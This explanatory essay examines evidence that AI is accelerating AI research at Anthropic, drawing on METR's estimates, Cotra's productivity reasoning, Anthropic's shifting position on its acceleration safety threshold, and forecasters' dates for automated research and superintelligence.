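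That essay also suggested that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview more computing power than expected from the trend, in which case the jump might be temporary. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration over the year as a whole. Computing power can still account for much of Anthropic's progress, since it was already growing quickly before progress sped up.

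### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, it would be at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Brinsa describes some of the evidence from interviews. One researcher said that coding a single idea once took a day or two, so some experiments were never run. The researcher said people now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. Nobody can rerun the year without AI, so METR had to weigh several plausible explanations, and outsiders can't check how it did so.

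ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much." He defended the redactions by saying that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgment of METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for the work.

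METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, or to AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers. Some growth rates show signs of having recently risen again, and if METR gave these signs too little weight, it may have underestimated the acceleration. They would be the more important evidence for a runaway, since they suggest that the pace is still increasing.

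### Doubling progress takes more than doubling research

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. Cotra reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to do so by more than a factor of two to double the total. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about AI's role.
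2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. After several months, the speed-up in researchers' work might have to be about 10 times.

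Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Ten times as many researchers working at normal speed would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

The conclusion is very sensitive to METR's estimates. The table applies her first two steps, assuming that software normally accounts for half of all progress. The first row also assumes that AI caused half of the acceleration, and the others use METR's guess of 80%.

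| Pace of progress, relative to before | AI's share of the extra speed | Pace of software progress due to AI | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 4.2 times | 18 times |

METR wouldn't be surprised by either the lowest or the highest value for the overall pace. The first row describes a company with useful coding tools, and the last describes one whose researchers do about four months of work every week.

 

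If the middle row is roughly right, it is also evidence about the experiment bottleneck. When the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double research output. A 2.4-fold increase would therefore mean that researchers can make up for limited computing power better than an elasticity of 0.5 allows.

### How much faster do people work?

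Direct evidence about individual productivity is too weak to support Cotra's calculation. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her figure of 10. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and agreement with Cotra's rough calculation doesn't make the polls much stronger evidence.

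METR has tested such impressions by experiment. In early 2025 it found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers from the same group now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and that the experiment may have missed the people and tasks that benefited most.

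METR's May 2026 survey shows how much the wording of the question matters. Respondents reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's experiment found a slowdown among a different group.

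Counts of lines of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Success rates are more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though nobody outside the company has audited the figure.

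In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim meant that AI helped as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely but said his timelines would be radically shorter if he believed it. METR's report seven months later implies a gain at least that large if its central estimate and Cotra's model are both right.

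### Anthropic's changing verdict

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but the company says its models aren't close to being able to do so.

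Anthropic's position changed quickly over the autumn. In September it still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

| Date (2026) | Document | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration of "less than a factor of 2" | Zinner |
| August | Private version of that report | Best estimate just below 2, but more than 2 "seems plausible" | Brinsa |
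| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Acceleration of at least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus for its stock market listing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold | Zinner |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain | Zinner |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models | Zinner |

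The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected rate of progress. The November decision doesn't necessarily conflict with the September finding either, since the decision relies partly on a forecast and the finding describes what Anthropic had observed. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

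A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores measure a model after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for a clear trend will notice an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that this had happened to it before. But outsiders can examine a measured acceleration more easily than a confidential forecast.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold even earlier, by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they hadn't. The review agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. METR calculated that figures in the private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown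 calls*, said that the public version "overall understates" what was happening.

Leighton Woodhouse reported in November that Anthropic had acknowledged its pace of progress could be twice that of 2024–2025, and concluded that the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. That conclusion goes too far if the term means AI building its successor without people. The threshold Anthropic says it has met is about the pace of progress, and METR found that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people.

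### The dates forecasters give

Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are often predicting different events. Some forecast when AI will be able to take over AI research, which is roughly when a takeoff would begin. Others forecast when superintelligence will arrive, or general AI, which can do nearly all intellectual work.

| Forecast | Event | Date | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, extending Anthropic's index | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then nearly full automation | Mid-2027, then the end of 2027 | Onset |
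| Lifland, AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (median) | Onset |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | Onset |
| Hinton, Bengio and colleagues | AI can automate research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Approach to onset |
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | Superintelligence | Within a year of November 2026 | Superintelligence |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion has produced AIs better than any human expert | Before 2029 (more than 50% likely) | Superintelligence |
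| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | General AI | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) | General AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | General AI | 2047 (median, on the same condition) | General AI |

Todd's dates, which Mowshowitz quotes, are close to a straight-line projection. Claude's share of "led" work rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that rate it would pass 50% around February 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. Shares often rise more slowly near the end, when only the hardest work remains. Even at 100%, the work wouldn't be fully automated as long as people supervised it, and Anthropic's graph still had no tasks that AI completed alone.

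Lifland and Kokotajlo both belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland took METR's report into account when he set his date. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam objects that OpenAI's research horizon is far behind it. Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right, because people working with AI assistants could double the pace of research well before AI can work unaided for 11 hours.

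The September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others is more cautious. It says some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be a large step towards automating AI research, but an AI could complete such projects and still depend on people to choose them. Some of the paper's authors are senior staff at AI companies, so they know more than outsiders about current progress but may share their employers' optimism.

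The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's report. Its demanding definition of general AI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The panel's date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

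The table's forecasts of onset and superintelligence fall within Vinge's window, which closes in 2030. The institute's medians fall after both that window and Kurzweil's date of 2045. If Reed is right that most professions lack the data an AI would need to practise them, AI could automate AI research by 2028 and general AI could still take until about 2050. So long a gap would be inconsistent with Patel's view that better AI research soon improves everything else.
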